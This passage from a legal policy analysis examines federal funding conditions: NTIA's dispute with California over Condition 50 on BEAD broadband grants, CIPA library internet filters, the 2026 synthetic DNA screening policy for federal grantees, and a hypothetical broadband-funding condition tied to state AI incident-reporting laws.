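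NTIA is probably right about what California signed, because one side cannot change a grant agreement by attaching a letter to it. Even van Schewick, who opposes Condition 50, said the letter preserved California's arguments without changing the terms.

Those arguments may still succeed. If Congress never gave NTIA the authority to impose Condition 50, California's signature doesn't give NTIA that authority. States that took pandemic aid in 2021 later won rulings against the tax-cut condition attached to it, so accepting federal money does not by itself end a state's right to object.

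California will find it harder to argue that the condition came as a surprise, because NTIA had published it almost a year earlier. The CPUC also called the grant terms vague (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). That is true of the phrase "other utility-style rules," but not of the ban on enforcing net neutrality laws. A better argument under the clear-notice rule would be that Congress itself never mentioned such a ban.

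The grant terms partly support the CPUC's claim that it cannot waive state law. Term 3 requires the state to comply with all applicable state laws, while Condition 50 bars it from enforcing some of them. NTIA would answer that the specific term overrides the general one. A California court might still rule that the commission had no power to promise this. That ruling would keep the net neutrality law enforceable but would not entitle the state to keep the money.

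In the letter, the CPUC also wrote that it would sign contracts with internet providers if and when the disagreements are resolved. Condition 50 protects a company only while it has a BEAD subgrant, so California can arguably enforce all its laws without breaking the condition until it signs those contracts. But until then, it can't use the grant to build networks.

NTIA's memo to providers, *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), tells states to copy the promise word for word into every provider contract. It also advises providers not to sign a contract without the promise and to report any state that leaves it out. California must therefore either give providers the protection it objects to or violate NTIA's rules, unless a court or a negotiation removes the condition first.

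### What each side can do next

Under general federal grant rules, NTIA could withhold payments, refuse to cover certain costs or terminate the award if California breaks the terms. According to the memo, changing or omitting the required language puts both the provider's subgrant and the state's award at risk.

A company whose contract includes the promise could use it as a defense if California fined or sued the company. Companies might have gained similar protection from Senator Cruz's AI pause, but only if judges had read the statute that way. Under Condition 50, the state itself grants the right by contract. Companies would probably keep that right even if a later administration dropped the condition, which would make it unusually hard to undo for an agency condition.

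California can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the BEAD statute sharply limits that court's review of NTIA's decisions. If the state had sued before accepting the grant, as van Schewick advised, it could have challenged the condition without first promising anything, but NTIA might have treated a missed deadline as a refusal. California could still sue before it signs any contracts with providers, or wait for NTIA to withhold money. As of early November, the state had reserved its right to sue but had not sued, and NTIA had rejected the letter without announcing a penalty.

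The condition restrains the state, its agencies and its local governments but does not mention private lawsuits, so customers may still be able to sue a provider where state law allows it.

### What other states did

California was the last state to accept BEAD money, according to Johnson, and some of the other states have similar rules. Washington State passed a net neutrality law in 2018, and federal officials signed its award on April 15, 2026 (WSBO's *Broadband Bulletin* (2026)). New York requires providers with more than 20,000 customers to offer low-income households a $15 or $20 plan. If Condition 50 is valid, New York can't enforce that law against a provider with BEAD money.

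Other states have written NTIA's terms into their own paperwork. The Arizona Commerce Authority (2026) drafted a provider contract that refers to the November 2025 terms "or as subsequently or further updated," so it also allows for changes NTIA has not yet made.

Because Condition 50 does not require repeal, a state can comply without changing its statutes, which makes the condition's effect hard to measure. If Washington State brings no net neutrality case against a BEAD provider in the next few years, the state may have held back because of the grant, or the provider may have obeyed the law.

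### How close the comparison with AI laws is

Both of NTIA's conditions use BEAD money to weaken state technology laws, but they differ in ways that would matter to a court.

| | Condition 50 | AI condition in section 5(a) of the executive order |
|---|---|---|
| State laws affected | Broadband prices, net neutrality and utility-style rules | "Onerous" AI laws on a list that Commerce has not published |
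| Money at risk | Construction grants | Non-deployment funds |
| Companies that benefit | BEAD-funded providers and their affiliates | Potentially every company covered by a law the state gives up |
| Link to broadband | The laws regulate the companies that build the networks | The laws might reduce demand for broadband |
| Form | A published grant term, repeated in provider contracts | An instruction to NTIA to issue a notice |
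| Status | In the grant terms, disputed by California | Not imposed |

Condition 50 differs from an ordinary crossover condition because the money and the laws both concern broadband. NTIA can at least explain how a price cap might affect a company's ability to finish a network. A court could uphold Condition 50 for that reason and still reject an AI condition. But if a court decided that NTIA's power to ensure "timely and effective" projects does not reach state rules for broadband companies, the agency would be very unlikely to succeed in using that power against AI laws.

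When Trump signed the AI order, The Markup (2025) reported that California could lose $1.8 billion, close to its full BEAD allocation. But the construction award leaves the state only about $440 million in non-deployment funds. Newsom would probably find it easier to refuse that money than a grant that would connect 270,000 homes and businesses.

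## Funding conditions that require safeguards

Federal officials used money to weaken state rules in the AI conditions of 2025 and the dispute over California's broadband grant, but Congress and the White House have also used it to require safeguards on technology. Under a 2000 law, libraries and schools must filter the internet to receive certain federal subsidies. Since 2024, two administrations have tried to make federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from companies that check their orders. Both conditions apply to the institution that receives the money, so no state has to pass a law.

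### Internet filters in libraries

Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) after learning that library patrons, including minors, were viewing pornography on public computers. The act set conditions on two kinds of federal help with internet access, "E-rate" discounts and library technology grants. The discounts were worth $58.5 million to libraries in the year ending June 2002, and Congress appropriated more than $149 million for the grants in fiscal 2002. To receive either, a library had to run software that blocked obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and images "harmful to minors" for minors. Librarians could turn the filter off for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes," though in the E-rate program only for adults.

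A group of libraries, patrons and website publishers sued. A three-judge district court ruled for them after a trial, holding that any public library that complied with CIPA would violate its patrons' right to free speech. If that was correct, the law failed one of the limits from *Dole*, because Congress may not pay a recipient to violate the Constitution. In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, but no opinion had the support of five justices.

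Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, asked whether a library would violate the Constitution if it installed filters on its own initiative. He thought it would not, because libraries have always chosen what to offer, most keep pornography off their shelves, and judges do not examine those choices closely. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, asked whether Congress could impose filters on libraries instead of leaving the decision to local officials. The answer depends heavily on which question a judge asks, because one library board's choice of software looks like ordinary librarianship, while a federal rule that leads thousands of boards to make the same choice looks more like censorship. Rehnquist's question follows more directly from *Dole*, where he had asked what the condition would lead the recipient to do.

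The libraries also argued that Congress was making them give up their own free speech rights in exchange for a subsidy. Rehnquist did not decide whether a public library, as part of the government, has such rights. He thought the claim would fail even if it did, because Congress may limit a program to the purposes it wants to pay for, and a library could still offer unfiltered access without federal help. He distinguished a 2001 case that struck down a restriction on federally funded lawyers for the poor, because those lawyers argued against the government in welfare disputes and libraries have no comparable role.

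The district court found that the filters blocked many pages that were "completely innocuous for both adults and minors." Rehnquist answered that a patron could ask a librarian to unblock a page, and that the Constitution does not protect people from embarrassment when they ask. The two justices who supplied the deciding votes also relied on this remedy. Anthony Kennedy thought there was little to the case if librarians unblocked material for adults without significant delay, but he left open challenges to the law's use in libraries that could not or did not do so. Stephen Breyer weighed the harm to speech against the law's aims and considered the burden on patrons comparatively small. Whether CIPA is constitutional in a particular library may therefore depend on how its staff respond to requests.

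In 2000, almost 17% of public libraries used filters on at least some computers, and only 7% used them on all. Most libraries therefore had to do something new to meet CIPA's condition, whereas many states were already moving toward a drinking age of 21 when Congress acted. But the law's definition of a filter sets no standard of accuracy, so a library can comply with software that misses a good deal of pornography and blocks pages about breast cancer. Libraries can reduce such errors by exempting categories such as "Medical" and "Education." Still, the number of libraries with a filter installed is a poor measure of how well children are protected.

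### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers can order custom DNA online from companies or make it in their own laboratories with a benchtop synthesizer. Someone could order the genes of a deadly virus and assemble them. Companies can reduce this risk by comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. The federal government first issued comprehensive screening guidance in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, but compliance was voluntary.

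Advances in AI have made screening more urgent. In June 2026, researchers and AI company executives published an open letter supporting mandatory screening, warning of a "real possibility" that lack of knowledge will become less of an obstacle to bad actors seeking biological weapons (quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Screening is therefore partly a safeguard against the misuse of AI, though it applies to DNA sales rather than to AI companies.

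President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to the first funding condition. Under the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, issued by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2024, agencies would require recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from providers that followed the framework's screening practices. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. From April 26, 2025, providers would screen sequences of 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of the genetic code) or more. From October 13, 2026, they would screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and look for customers who might be ordering a dangerous sequence in pieces.

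On May 5, 2025, nine days after the planned start, President Trump ordered the office to "revise or replace" the framework within 90 days, according to the text reproduced by Rutgers. Experts disagreed about whether the framework still applied in the meantime. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* treats it as rescinded and reports confusion among academic researchers, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats it as still in force. The second reading fits the order's wording better, but laboratory managers had no easy way to be sure. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called for enforcement of the screening requirement, although the replacement framework did not yet exist. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked the White House about the replacement on June 24, 2026, more than 400 days after the order.

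The White House issued the new policy on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences money must buy only from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening systems. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

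| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that a supplier complies | Mainly the supplier's own statement | Screening through a system that NIST has verified |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited offline exceptions |
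| Planned date of full effect | October 2026 | October 2027 |

Federal testing gives suppliers less room to comply in name only than a self-certified standard does, and far less than CIPA gives libraries. The penalties are also severe. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But the policy will reach the 50-nucleotide standard a year later than the 2024 plan would have, assuming that NIST finishes its work on time. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford questions whether that money is assured, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Science.

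The legal risk looks smaller than it was for the immigration terms on transport and housing grants. A rule about where researchers buy their DNA concerns the research that the grants support, so relatedness should be easy to show. But the executive branch wrote the condition, so another administration can revise it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, anticipated this problem in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), which urged Congress to write the condition into law.

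### Buyers without federal money

The condition covers most of the market, but a person who wants to make a biological weapon can avoid it by buying DNA without a federal grant. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of U.S. customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. By a separate estimate, about 25% of U.S. human pathogen research is not federally funded.

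A company that sells to both universities and private customers may find it simpler to screen every order than to keep two systems, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the policy will have this effect. A supplier with only private customers has no such reason to screen, and can charge less if it skips the checks. NTI notes that major U.S. synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the whole domestic market. These companies have a commercial interest in the law because it would remove less careful rivals' cost advantage, but their account of the gap could still be right.

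Esvelt also worries that an attacker could buy fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines and does not apply abroad. Congress could close some of these gaps by regulating suppliers directly, as bipartisan bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would do. NTI wants Congress to combine the bills into one law early in 2027. That law would cover every supplier except foreign ones that sell only outside the United States, and it would apply whether or not the buyer has federal money.

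### An illustration: withholding broadband money over AI incident reporting

A funding condition could also require states to regulate AI companies. As a hypothetical example, Congress could tell NTIA to withhold 5% of a state's BEAD non-deployment funds unless the state had an AI incident reporting law by a fixed date. The law would have to make developers of the most capable models report to a state agency, within 15 days, any incident in which a model contributed to a death or serious injury, and fine developers that failed to report. States with frontier-model laws, such as California, might qualify with few changes.

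West Virginia has an unusually large sum at stake for its size. Brian McGrail's estimate of its leftover BEAD money comes to roughly $570 million, and the state's budget is about $20.4 billion:

- Loss: 5% × $570 million = $28.5 million
- Share of one year's budget: $28.5 million ÷ $20.4 billion = about 0.14%

This is well below half of one percent, the upper bound Roberts gave for South Dakota's loss in *Dole*, so a coercion claim would almost certainly fail. The statute would not be commandeering either, because the state could refuse the condition and lose the money.

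The condition would satisfy the general welfare requirement, but whether it gives states clear notice would depend on the drafting. The statute gives a date, a percentage and a list of what the state law must contain, but the phrase "contributed to" could be unclear. If a driver crashes while talking to a chatbot, a state might not know whether its law must require a report. Congress could reduce the problem by defining the phrase or by publishing a model law that automatically qualifies.

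The independent constitutional bar would raise a free speech question because the state would be compelling companies to disclose information. Federal funding would not make a free speech violation lawful, so a judge following *American Library Association* would ask whether West Virginia could constitutionally pass the reporting law on its own. A duty to give an agency basic facts about an injury seems fairly safe, but a duty to publish an opinion on how dangerous a product is would be easier to challenge.

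Relatedness would be the statute's weakest point. BEAD pays for broadband, and incident reports do not help anyone build a network or get online. Congress could argue that people will use the internet more if they trust AI services, but NTIA would need a similar argument to defend Trump's AI condition, with the opposite conclusion about regulation. The statute might survive because Congress had written it, but its supporters could not easily call Trump's condition unrelated to broadband.

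Congress could attach conditions to funding more closely related to AI, such as the new funds in Senator Cruz's 2025 plan, which states could have spent on AI infrastructure. But Utah's share would have been about $3.6 million, so a 5% penalty would have cost it only $180,000, which a legislature might ignore. To put real pressure on states, Congress would have to create a larger AI grant, raise the percentage or use funding less closely related to AI.

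Another drawback of BEAD is that it is not an annual grant like highway aid. Once West Virginia had received all its BEAD money, it could repeal the reporting law without losing any of it, unless Congress had required repayment. A penalty on an annual grant would be more likely to keep the law in place.

### Objections from federalism and from supporters of direct regulation

People who opposed the 2025 Senate plan because they wanted states to decide for themselves have reason to oppose this statute too. Congress would be using rural internet money to influence how states regulate software companies, and O'Connor objected to a similar use of road money to influence beer sales. A governor who thought incident reports were useless would have to sign the law or explain losing $28.5 million, and voters might blame the governor either way.

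Supporters could answer that a state would lose little money by refusing, and that states would remain free to adopt stricter rules. If every state accepted, each would gain a law, so there would be no regulatory vacuum. The results would therefore differ from those of the AI pause, but that difference does not answer the objection that Congress should leave the decision to the states.

Advocates of direct federal regulation would object that the statute is a roundabout way to collect incident reports, since Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to make developers report to one federal agency. Under the funding condition, a company might have to report the same incident to dozens of states with different forms and definitions, while states that declined the money could leave their residents without a reporting rule. If Congress prescribed every detail to prevent this, the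 states would mostly be copying a federal law. The DNA policy supports this objection, since its main gap comes from reaching buyers through their grants.

A funding condition may still be easier to enact. A direct reporting duty would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, whereas Congress might pass a change in grant terms through reconciliation. The Byrd rule would make that uncertain, because the government would save little if most states complied. The White House needed no vote for the DNA condition, and it issued the 2026 policy when Congress had passed neither bill.
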